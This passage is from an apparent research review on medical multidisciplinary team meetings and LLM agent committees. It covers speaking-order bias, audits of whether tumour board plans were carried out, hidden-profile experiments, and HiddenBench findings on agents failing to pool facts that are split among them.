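A program can remove several causes of unequal talk by giving each agent one turn per round and preventing interruptions. It can also separate chairing from specialist advice by leaving the chairing to a synthesiser with no specialty. In the four London teams, surgeons chaired the meetings, and the more they contributed as surgeons, the lower they scored as chairs, perhaps because it is hard to do both at once. Rank may still matter in an AI committee, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents sometimes defer to a role label.

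Equal turns don't guarantee equal influence, because an agent that speaks second has already read what the first one wrote. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested the effect of speaking order in committees of three agents, two running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents answered each multiple-choice question in a fixed order over four rounds, reading everything written so far before each answer. The committee's answer was the majority answer in the last round. The study tested ten pairs of models on about 800 questions from four general, scientific and mathematical collections, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

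To measure influence, they also had each model answer the questions alone. On roughly 45% of the questions, the two models disagreed and the committee gave one of their answers. They used these questions to count how often the committee gave each model's answer. It gave the stronger model's answer substantially less often when that model spoke last, and it was also less accurate. The models, questions and number of turns were the same in both conditions, so the speaking order caused the difference.

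The experiment doesn't fully isolate the advantage of going first. When the stronger agent spoke last, it followed two copies of the same weaker model, which would often agree with each other. It might therefore have deferred to the majority rather than to the first speaker. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing the stronger agent between the weaker ones, or by using a committee of two. The models are also older than the current leading ones, which may be less likely to defer.

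In another experiment, the effect of speaking order had mostly faded by the closing remarks. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent in all six orders. In the early rounds, all the agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. The partisan agents had positions to return to, whereas an agent answering a science question is supposed to change its mind when it reads a convincing argument. A medical committee is closer to the second case, so a few more rounds may not undo the effect of a bad opening argument.

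Order can also favour whoever comes last. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which agents wrote their opinions independently, the program showed these opinions together, and those placed later in the text had more influence. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on whether agents write in sequence or read a finished set of opinions. In Bai and colleagues' simulated department, the agents speak in turn, so early reports could sway later ones. MedAgents and AI Consilium avoid this by collecting separate first opinions, but the program still has to list them in some order.

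The filmed meetings are little help in predicting any of this. Surgeons started many of the exchanges, but nobody varied the speaking order, so their influence could have come from speaking first, from rank or from knowing the patient. The likely mechanism is the same in both settings, since people and agents alike hear someone else's answer before settling on their own. That is a reason to expect anchoring in both, though the evidence from machines is more direct.

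Agents that talked more did not reliably win arguments in these committees. Xu and colleagues instructed some agents to be more or less extraverted, which mainly changed the length of their explanations and had no consistent effect on who prevailed. Instructing the stronger agent to be less agreeable restored some of its influence when it spoke last and made the committee more accurate. Anyone auditing an AI committee would therefore learn more from checking whose initial answer becomes the final one than from counting words.

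### Tired doctors and long transcripts

*An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* brings together several theories of why people's decisions get worse after they have made many. In some, self-control draws on a reserve that runs down. In others, people's motivation shifts, or they weigh further effort against what it will achieve. None of these obviously applies to a program that starts a new conversation for each patient, because the base model is the same for the seventieth case as for the first and its input contains nothing from the earlier cases.

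The nearest equivalent would be a transcript so long that the model uses it less well. This could happen within one case if the agents argue at length, or across cases if a developer keeps the whole list in a single conversation. Nobody seems to have tested transcript length separately in an AI committee. In a pilot for their experiment, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round. This suggests that further discussion would help little, but they found no sign of a decline. Those debates were only twelve messages about an exam question, far less text than a patient's full record and several specialists' reports.

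Researchers could easily test whether an AI committee's answers get worse over a long session by giving it the same case in a fresh conversation and again after 10, 30 and 70 other patients in the same transcript. If the answers got worse, the developer could clear the transcript between patients. Without such a test, the decline in the filmed meetings is no reason to expect one in AI committees, because the main suspected cause is human tiredness.

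Missing information lowers the quality of a discussion whether or not anyone is tired. In the filmed meetings, members asked and answered more questions when there were administrative problems, such as a late pathology report, presumably to fill the gap. An agent can ask the same questions, but it will get a useful reply only if the developer has connected it to the hospital's records or to a person who can find out.

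The same limit applies to an agent prompted to act as a specialist nurse, even if the developer guarantees it as many turns as the surgeon. That agent might usefully ask who is at home with Mrs Hale, but someone who has talked to her would have to answer.

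## Why recommendations are not carried out: twelve NHS teams

A team's recommendation helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers use "implementation" to mean that the patient receives the recommended treatment. They can usually check this in the patient's notes, which makes implementation easier to study than survival or the quality of a decision.

*Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings for patients with chronic diseases* (Raine, Wallace and colleagues, 2014) reports how often staff carried out the plans made by twelve NHS teams in and around London. Four teams treated cancer, four mental illness and two heart failure, and the other two were memory clinics. The researchers sat in on 370 meetings, noted the plan for each patient and usually checked the records three months later. The teams knew that their decisions were being studied, but not that anyone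 would check whether they were carried out. They discussed 3,184 patients and made a plan for 2,654 of them. The records were good enough to judge 2,512 of these plans, and staff had carried out 78% of those. The rate was 84% in the gynaecological cancer team and 70% across the mental health teams.

### More professions, lower odds

Raine and colleagues found that the odds of a recommendation being carried out were 25% lower with each additional profession at the meeting (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.87), after adjusting for the type of disease, the deprivation of the patient's area and how well team members worked together. Policy-makers had expected the opposite, because they thought a wider mix of professions would produce better decisions, which staff would be more likely to carry out.

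Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A team that carries out 80% of its plans has odds of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each extra profession multiplies those odds by 0.75.

| Extra professions | Odds | Plans carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 80% |
| One | 3.00 | 75% |
| Two | 2.25 | 69% |
| Three | 1.69 | 63% |

One extra profession would therefore cost this team five percentage points, and three would cost it 17.

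The raw figures show hardly any such decline. Staff carried out 81% of plans from meetings with one to three professions, 77% with four or five, and 79% with six or seven. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.90, which could easily be due to chance. The association became clear only after adjustment for disease type and the other factors. The cancer teams had many professions and carried out most of their plans, which masked the decline among the other teams.

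That decline came mainly from the mental health teams and memory clinics. In the mental health teams, implementation fell from 76% with three professions to 67% with four. In the memory clinics, it fell from 97% with two professions to 74% with six, but part of this was because the clinic with fewer professions mainly made diagnoses, while the other also planned care. The cancer and heart failure teams showed no consistent decline. A test of whether the association varied by disease fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

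Raine and colleagues looked for explanations in their observations and in interviews with 53 team members. In the mental health and memory teams, meetings with more professions tended to cover more subjects. Discussion might move from a patient's medication to housing to work without anyone summing up what the team had decided about each. Written records were inconsistent, so the key worker responsible for the patient could not always look up which suggestions the team had agreed on. Professions also disagreed about their goals. One nurse said that social workers defended "a person's right to be mad", while nurses wanted to get the patient well.

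The plans also differed in difficulty. A cancer team often recommends a treatment that national guidelines already specify. A mental health team may decide to persuade a patient to take medication, or to ask another agency to find the patient housing. A service whose patients have more complicated lives may also need more professions, so the difficulty of the work could explain some of the association.

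Doctors tended to dominate the teams that carried out the most plans. Raine and colleagues suggest that doctors share a medical outlook, which shapes both the decisions they make and the ones they carry out. A team might therefore carry out a high proportion of its plans partly because it didn't hear from the people who would have objected to them.

### Goals, team climate and deprivation

Clear goals seemed to help teams carry out their plans. In the teams that carried out most of them, members agreed that the meeting's purpose was to recommend treatment. These teams also tended to have a permanent chair who kept the discussion on decisions, and a list of patients drawn up in advance. One mental health nurse, by contrast, admitted never being quite sure what the meetings were for. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it does not include an odds ratio.

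The researchers measured team climate with a questionnaire about shared aims, whether members felt free to take part, standards of work and support for new ideas. *Determinants of treatment plan implementation in multidisciplinary team meetings* (Raine, Xanthopoulou and colleagues, 2014) reports that the odds of implementation nearly doubled with each extra point on the score (odds ratio 1.96). The teams' scores ran only from 3.31 to 4.32, so one point is roughly the gap between the lowest-scoring team and the highest. The estimate also rests on only twelve scores, one for each team. Without adjustment, teams with scores below 4 carried out 78% of their plans and the rest carried out 79%.

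The odds that a recommendation was carried out were 0.60 times as high for patients from the most deprived fifth of areas as for those from the least deprived fifth. The raw rates were 73% and 85%. Missed appointments and changes of circumstances, such as leaving the team's care, accounted for 27% of the decisions not carried out in the two most deprived fifths and 15% in the other three. Whether the team had mentioned the patient's preferences did not explain the gap and had no detectable relation to implementation overall. This doesn't show that preferences are unimportant, because a team may be most likely to mention them when a patient has already expressed doubts.

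### What the study counted as a failure

Some of the decisions counted as unimplemented were not real failures. Of those with follow-up information, 6% depended on a condition that was never met. For example, Mrs Hale's surgeon would not offer her the operation if her lymph node turned out to contain cancer. That would follow the team's plan, but an auditor might record the surgery as not carried out. The study also counted some treatments as unimplemented because they went ahead after the three-month limit.

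For another 306 decisions, the notes did not show whether anyone had acted. The researchers counted these as failures too, because staff often don't write down that something did not happen. But this would make a team with poor notes seem to carry out fewer plans than it did, and poor documentation was one of the problems in the teams behind the main result.

Raine and colleagues did not assess whether the plans were right, and they also point out that staff can carry out a bad decision. Their study gives good reason to doubt that adding professions is enough to get more plans carried out, but it is weak evidence that adding a profession does harm. Nobody assigned professions to meetings at random, and the result depends heavily on the adjustment and on six of the twelve teams.

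### The reasons in other audits

An audit of 363 recommendations from British cancer meetings found that doctors had not carried out 71 of them (19.5%). In 32 of these cases, doctors learned details of the patient's other illnesses after the meeting. New clinical information emerged in 24 cases, and in 13 the patient wanted something else. The median time from meeting to treatment was normally 24 days, but it was 35 days when doctors switched to a different active treatment. Many of the other illnesses presumably existed when the team met, so better preparation might have avoided some of the delay.

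In more recent audits, patient choice tends to be the main reason recommendations are not carried out. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* (Brülhart, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of whether breast cancer patients received the recommended treatment. The share who did ranged from 17% to 93%, but it was above 80% in 13 of the studies. Twelve studies reported patient preference as a main reason for not following the recommendation. Schweiger and colleagues, who covered many kinds of cancer, found that it was the most common reason in studies from 2025.

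Five audits give enough detail to compare the reasons:

- Walter, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer*, followed 725 recommendations in Munich but lost track of many patients who had treatment elsewhere.
- Gennheimer, Akhoundova and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, reviewed a year of meetings in Bern about a cancer of the bone marrow.
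- Kandemir, Roeper and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival*, examined colorectal cancer in Oldenburg.
- Javier-González, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Age and Comorbidities On Therapeutic Decision-making Among Older Patients*, studied people aged 65 and over with digestive cancers in Liestal, Switzerland.
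- *Molecular tumor board in advanced sarcoma* covers a board that recommends drugs according to the genetic changes in a patient's tumour.

| Audit | Carried out | Not carried out | Patient's choice | Medical reasons or death | No reason known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, lung | 81% | 138 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Bern, myeloma | 86% | 28 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Oldenburg, colorectal | 89% | 52 | 23 | 7 | 20 |
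| Liestal, digestive, over 65 | 82% | 71 | 42 | up to 35 | not given |
| Advanced sarcoma | 58% | 30 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

In the Liestal figures, the reasons overlap because some patients had more than one. The sarcoma board is the clear exception to the general pattern because 16 of its patients died before the recommended treatment could begin.

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each audit set its own rules. The Munich audit normally allowed four weeks for treatment, whereas Raine and colleagues allowed three months. In Bern, a patient who had the recommended treatment but missed a recommended test still counted as following the plan. In Oldenburg, if the board had only suggested considering a treatment, the patient counted as following the advice whether or not the treatment went ahead. Under that rule, a board could raise its score by making vaguer recommendations.

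"Patient's choice" also covers different situations. In Oldenburg, 16 of the 23 patients in this group had refused chemotherapy, and one had refused all contact. The notes in Bern seldom recorded why a patient refused. A patient might fear the side effects or live too far from the hospital, or the doctor might have explained the treatment badly.

Recommendations to join a clinical trial were carried out much less often than recommendations for treatment. The Bern board suggested a trial in 104 cases, but the patient joined a trial in only 33 of them. When a reason was recorded, it was that the patient decided against joining, the trial had not opened, the patient did not qualify or the insurer would not pay. More discussion among the specialists would not have removed these obstacles, although some could have been checked for beforehand.

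### When departing from the plan is right

Gennheimer and colleagues judged all 28 departures in Bern justified. A team bases its recommendation on what it knows that day, and the patient's doctor may learn more the next morning. Suppose the meeting had recommended surgery for Mrs Hale without hearing about her husband. If she then chose radiotherapy so she could stay at home, an auditor would record a failure, even though she would have the treatment that suited her better.

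Older patients often depart from the plan, perhaps because teams know too little about them. Frailty appeared in the records of only 6.5% of the discussions in Liestal, although Javier-González and colleagues note that up to 40% of older people with these cancers are frail. They worked from written summaries, so members may have discussed frailty more often than the records show. *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 211 breast cancer patients aged 60 and over in Shanghai. The researchers assessed the patients' health, memory and daily functioning but did not share the results with the team. When the team recommended chemotherapy, 80% of patients with few other illnesses received it as planned, compared with 54% of those with more. The study did not collect the reasons for departing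 from the plan, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result is only suggestive.

One study in the review by Brülhart and colleagues found the reverse, that patients over 65 followed the recommendations more often than younger ones. The team in that study had recommended chemotherapy to 28% of patients over 65, compared with 64% of those under 50. A gentler plan may have been easier for older patients to accept. Brülhart and colleagues caution that departing from the guidelines for an older patient is not necessarily poor care, because trials have often excluded such patients.

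A plan can also go ahead when it suits the patient badly. Researchers observed 35 meetings and 37 clinic appointments at four head and neck cancer centres in northern England, in a study summarised by NIHR Evidence. The teams usually settled on one treatment, often the one with the best survival, and a member then presented it to the patient with little information about the alternatives. Patients usually accepted it, even though some might have cared more about being able to speak or swallow. An audit of how often these centres carried out their plans might still have rated them highly.

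### Why patients who follow the plan live longer

In Oldenburg, median survival was 78 months among patients who followed the board's recommendations and 65 months among those who did not. Kandemir and colleagues conclude that following the recommendations was crucial to the benefit. But a third of the patients who followed them had stage I cancer, the earliest stage, compared with 6% (three patients) of those who did not. Stage I patients generally live longest, and their plan is often an operation and then check-ups, which is easier to follow than months of chemotherapy.

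The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, age and general fitness. It also remained when they compared only the patients who had refused by choice, which should have removed those too ill for the treatment. This makes the result more convincing, but there were only 23 such patients, and they may have differed in ways the notes did not record, such as having nobody to help at home. Some of the difference could also be a real effect of the treatment, since the boards were recommending drugs tested in trials.

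The immortal time bias in the Bonn study of repeated tumour board meetings can also occur here, because a patient who dies before treatment starts counts as not having followed the plan. Kandemir and colleagues left out patients who died within 30 days of diagnosis, and they describe an earlier study that shows how much early deaths can affect the results. In that study, 52% of patients who followed their board's plan were alive after five years, compared with 34% of those who had not followed it or had never been discussed. Among patients who survived at least six weeks, the figures were 63% and 58%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

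Brülhart and colleagues found five breast cancer studies that compared patients who did and did not receive the recommended treatment. All five reported better survival or fewer recurrences in patients who received it. Four also found that older patients were more likely to depart from the plan. We would expect five studies with the same bias to agree, so their agreement adds little evidence that following the recommendation improved outcomes.

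### What an AI committee needs to ask

An AI committee produces a text, and a doctor and a patient decide what to do with it. The London study therefore gives no direct reason to think that adding a pharmacist agent would reduce the number of plans that go ahead. However, one of the suggested causes could also affect an AI committee. If seven agents each contribute advice about drugs, housing and work, and the synthesiser lists it all without deciding what to recommend, the doctor is no better off than the key worker with patchy notes. A developer could test whether the report is clear by asking several doctors to read it, write down what it recommends, and compare their answers.

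Missing facts are a more serious problem. The exam questions and published cases used to test AI committees usually include little about what the patient wants, how frail the patient is or whether the treatment went ahead. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of people's health conversations with chatbots, notes that users often leave out important details at first because they don't know what matters. One user asked how to lower a blood test result and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and that nothing could be done.

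Some newer tests do include the patient's wishes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), every case states what the patient or their representative wants, and the model chooses between two reasonable recommendations. This tests how a model weighs a stated preference, but not whether it would request the preference if the case left it out.

Models have done poorly when researchers tested how well they ask questions. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), models questioned simulated patients, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for covering the relevant information, at 0.385. Even after 20 rounds of questions, the strongest model did worse than was possible with the full patient profile. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which instructing models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Current models are much stronger and may ask better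 questions, so these results don't show what they can do, but are a reason to test them.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) is a stricter test, with 333 tasks written by clinicians. It checks whether the model asked certain essential questions and reached the right diagnosis, since a model can guess correctly without asking about a crucial symptom. Developers can also build this questioning into the program. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a step that identifies which missing fact would best separate the plausible answers and tries to obtain it before the model replies. The step relies on a prepared map of relevant facts, so if the map covered only medical facts, the program would not ask who looks after Mrs Hale's husband.

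A model can also know a patient's preference and barely act on it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on one cancer case and one heart case, each time adding a different statement of the patient's wishes, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but their ratings of how aggressive the recommended treatment was moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. When a statement should have pushed the treatment in a particular direction, the rating moved that way 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

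A small change in a recommendation can be right, because some preferences should make little difference to a particular patient's treatment. Basu did not ask doctors how far the recommendations should have moved, and the models rated their own answers. With only two cases, the percentages are very rough. The more useful finding is that a reply can mention a preference without reflecting it, so a developer should compare the recommendations with and without the preference. In the part of the experiment closest to a committee, Basu had a second agent review GPT-5.2's recommendations as an ethics auditor. The review changed none of the measures, but Basu ran it only once, on one case.

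These tests end with the model's answer. To learn whether doctors and patients act on it, researchers would have to audit AI recommendations the way they audit tumour boards, by checking the notes a few months later and recording who changed the plan and why. They should record the doctor's decision and the patient's separately, since a doctor may reject the advice before the patient hears it. Without those reasons, a high rate of uptake could mean that the advice was good or that doctors had stopped checking it.

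The survival comparison would be misleading here too. Doctors would probably overrule the committee most often for their frailest patients, so patients who received its plan would live longer even if its advice were no better than the doctor's own. Researchers could avoid this by showing doctors the committee's advice for a random selection of patients, then comparing all of those patients with all the others, whether or not the doctor followed the advice.

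## Facts only one member holds: the hidden profile experiments

Some plans fall through because of a fact that someone at the meeting knew but did not mention. Audits can rarely detect this. If a doctor discovers a patient's heart disease a week after the meeting, an auditor reading the notes can't tell whether the nurse knew about it during the meeting. Psychologists can study the problem directly because in an experiment they decide who knows what.

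### Choosing a student president

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 characteristics, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good characteristics, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In 18 groups, every member read all the characteristics, and 83% of those groups chose A.

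Another 38 groups received the same information, split among their members. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. They also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. B therefore looked better to most members, although together they had enough information to prefer A. This arrangement is called a hidden profile. Across the two versions Stasser and Titus tried, only 18% of groups chose A.

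Discussion did not correct the false impression. In the version that favoured B, 61% of members preferred him before they talked and 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A all included at least two members who had liked him from the start. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion, so the second version divided members' initial support between B and C. These groups did no better. All the students had heard in advance that other members might have different information.

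Mrs Hale's meeting could follow the same pattern. Suppose everyone has read a referral that describes a small tumour in an otherwise healthy woman, which makes surgery the obvious choice. Only the chest physician has seen her poor breathing tests, only the radiologist has noticed the lymph node, and only the nurse knows about her husband. Each of them might still favour surgery, because it would take all three facts together to change the plan.

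The "best" candidate in the student experiment was the one with the most good points, but a student could reasonably prefer B because of a single policy. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving each characteristic a score and paying people to find the option with the highest total. Their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

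Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The figure probably compares odds, because a ratio of percentages would limit groups with split facts to a 12.5% success rate, and some do better than that. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about heart specialists' meetings, notes that Lu and colleagues also found that groups meeting online shared information and made decisions about as well as groups meeting in person. The problem therefore doesn't depend on meeting in person, which matters for agents that exchange only text.

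Talking more does not seem to solve the problem either. The Psychologist describes a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch that covered 72 studies and 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more of the information that only one or a few members had tended to make better decisions, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it.

### Physicians with different halves of a case

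Students choosing between fictional politicians may not behave like doctors, who are trained to take a history and have a reason to care about the answer. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) repeated the experiment with teams of three physicians, who had two invented cases to diagnose. The researchers gave some of the facts about each case to all three physicians and divided the rest among them. The physicians were more likely to discuss the facts they all had, and they raised those facts earlier.

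Timing matters because a team may settle on a diagnosis before the less familiar facts come up. Team leaders partly compensated by repeating more of the case information than other members did. As the discussion went on, they also repeated, steadily more often, facts that had come from a single member.

Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) used the same design in a second paper, also titled *Diagnosing groups*. They found that teams diagnosed more accurately when they brought out more of the facts that only one member held, but not when they brought out more of the facts everyone held. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same among groups choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Neither experiment controlled how much a group disclosed, so better groups may simply have been better at both disclosing facts and reaching the right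 answer. But general ability doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of fact, because more capable groups should have brought out more of both.

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, came closest to ordinary hospital conditions. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. The three watched different recordings of an interview with an actor playing a patient, and then met to work out the diagnosis. In half the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on a fact that appeared in only one recording. The teams gave a wrong diagnosis significantly more often in these cases than in the others.

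These teams had a clear order of rank, and a student might hesitate to contradict a resident. But rank was present in every case, so it alone can't explain the extra errors when only one recording contained a crucial fact. It could still have contributed to those errors if the student held that fact. The teams had also never worked together, whereas members of a weekly tumour board may have learned what to ask one another.

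### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Facts that every member knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them, so they can dominate a discussion even when nobody is timid or biased. Stasser and Titus assumed that members mention only a sample of what they know. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance, because the chance that all four leave it out is 24% (0.7⁴).

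A group is less likely to hear everything it needs when the right answer depends on several private facts. If there are four, each with a 30% chance of being mentioned, the group hears all four less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). Even if each member has an 80% chance of mentioning a private fact, the group hears all four only 41% of the time, and a group of seven members with one private fact each hears all seven 21% of the time.

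Preferences add to the problem because people tend to recall and mention points that support the option they already favour, and in a hidden profile most members favour the wrong one. After their discussions, the students with split facts recalled more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the outset. They did not recall significantly more of his bad points, which the other members could have told them.

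Members may also forget what they read. The students had to hand back the candidate descriptions before they met, and Lightle and colleagues traced part of the difficulty in their own experiment to forgetting. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes the failure partly to people's inability to correct for repetition, so that a point they hear three times counts for more than one they hear once.

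Not all of these causes exist in an AI committee. An agent doesn't forget its facts between reading and speaking, because the program includes them in every request to the model. But if agents mention only some of their facts, a fact that only one of them holds is less likely to come up than a fact they all hold, just as in a group of people. An agent that writes down an early opinion may also go on defending it. Hidden profiles should therefore cause trouble for AI committees whenever the agents choose what to mention.

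### Fifteen models and a flooded village

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people and took the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 proposed. They kept the proposed tasks that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually got wrong with only their own share. This selected tasks in which the facts every agent holds point the wrong way, and nobody knows how often that happens with real patients. They ran these checks before any discussion, so they did not choose tasks because discussion was known to fail on them.

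In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate. They can go to West City, East Town or North Hill, and only one route is safe. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Destination | What all four know | What single members know | What follows from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| West City | The route crosses a bridge. Hotels are ready with supplies. | One knows that the river is just below the bridge. Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. | The bridge will flood. |
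| East Town | The route uses a tunnel. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | One knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Another knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. | The tunnel is impassable. |
| North Hill | There is a driveway and a set of walking trails. A mudslide has covered the trails. The school offers little privacy. | Nothing | The driveway is still open. |

North Hill is the right answer, but it looks worst to someone who knows only the common facts. No single private fact is enough to correct this. The leader who knows the height of the river has no reason to expect it to rise. The leader who knows about the fire doesn't know that the truck was near the tunnel. Each pair has to combine its two facts, and the program doesn't tell the agents that some of them know things the others don't.

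Li and colleagues gave 96 people this task and the two others they had written. The participants worked in groups of four, chatting online for up to 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was right. Groups of four GPT-4.1 agents did the same tasks. The percentages are the share of individual members who chose correctly.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
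| Split facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Split facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 agents reasoned better than people when given all the facts, but were worse at pooling facts that were split among them. Discussion closed about half of the performance gap between split and complete information for the people, but less than a third of it for the agents. The comparison rests on three puzzles and 24 groups of paid volunteers, so it is weak evidence that people are better than machines at pooling facts. The agents were also told to keep each message to one or two sentences. This probably did little harm, because each agent had only one private fact and up to 15 turns to mention it.

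Across all 65 tasks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with the facts split among them were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Single agents given all the facts, with no discussion, were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro came closest to overcoming the problem, at 67.1% after discussion compared with 98.1% for a single agent given all the facts. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups, and the GPT-5 models were hardly better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini.

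Agents from the better models sometimes noticed when they had learned something, and one replied, "Your point about the dam is new to me." Agents from weaker models agreed on East Town before any of them had mentioned the facts about the tunnel.

### What helped the agents

A group can fail because its members don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. To find out which was the problem, Li and colleagues had the program add all of an agent's facts to that agent's first message. They tested this and two less forceful remedies on 18 of the tasks.

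| Share of agents correct | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| A secretary summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure of everything | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

When forced to disclose their facts, the agents solved nearly every task, which suggests that they had little difficulty combining facts and failed because they didn't share them. This also explains why the secretary, an extra agent that summarised what the others had disclosed, was of limited use to GPT-4.1. It could keep the agents from forgetting facts, but only those that someone had already mentioned.

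The exchange protocol is the most practical of the three for agents that can't disclose everything. For two rounds, each agent has to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the current favourite may be wrong, much as a hospital checklist requires a team to cover certain points. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The protocol doesn't tell the agents that their information differs. Because it requires both facts and counterarguments, the experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

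The starting scores in this experiment are surprisingly low. After ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.7%, compared with 32% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. The 18 tasks used here may have been unusually hard, so the score each remedy reached is a better guide to its value than the size of the improvement.

Instructions alone were less effective. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% with ordinary discussion, 36.7% when the agents were told that others might have different information, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything they knew. Asking them to be more cooperative made no real difference. Agents told to share still decide what is worth saying, a choice they don't have when a program copies the facts into the transcript.

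### More rounds, more agents and a dissenter

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds strengthened a wrong consensus. With only three tasks, the fall could easily be due to chance, but the figures give no reason to expect much from longer discussions.

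Larger groups generally gained less from talking. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's score by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. Each group size had its own tasks, and the larger sizes had only five each. Because every added agent brought another fact that the group needed, the tasks for larger groups were probably harder by design. That added difficulty would arise for a developer who divided a record into seven parts instead of three, but not for a hospital that added a second radiologist with the same scans.

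The effect of appointing a dissenter depended on the model. When Li and colleagues instructed one of the four agents to be adversarial, GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from zero to 27.8%. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's score fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Its agents had been sharing their facts well, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted this. GPT-4.1-mini's score barely changed with one dissenter and was highest when all four agents were instructed to be adversarial.

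Three puzzles are too few to establish the right number of dissenters for any model, but the mixed results make it risky to add one as a general precaution. An agent told to object may have no new fact to offer, unlike a member in the minority whose correct view the others suppress. A developer would have to test the dissenter with the model in use, and again after replacing that model.

### Newer models

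Most of the 15 models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on twelve models. The newest, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, still had the problem despite its better reasoning. It was right on 95.4% of tasks when every agent had all the facts, but only 43.1% when the facts were split and the agents spoke in a fixed rotation. The second score is above the average in the original study but below Gemini-2.5-Pro's score.

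Babu and colleagues then replaced the fixed rotation with a controller, a program that decides after each message what should happen next. Every agent first reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these estimates and the transcript to judge how uncertain the group is, how far its members disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then chooses one of four requests:

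- to challenge the leading answer;
- to explain a disagreement;
- to supply a fact that nobody has mentioned;
- to hear from a member who has said little.

The first two requests go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. With a rule-based version of the controller, DeepSeek-v4-Pro reached 100%. The average across the twelve models was 83%, compared with 26% for the fixed rotation. In a separate test, performance fell most when the request to hear from a quiet member was removed. This fits the physician results, where leaders asked more questions than other members did.

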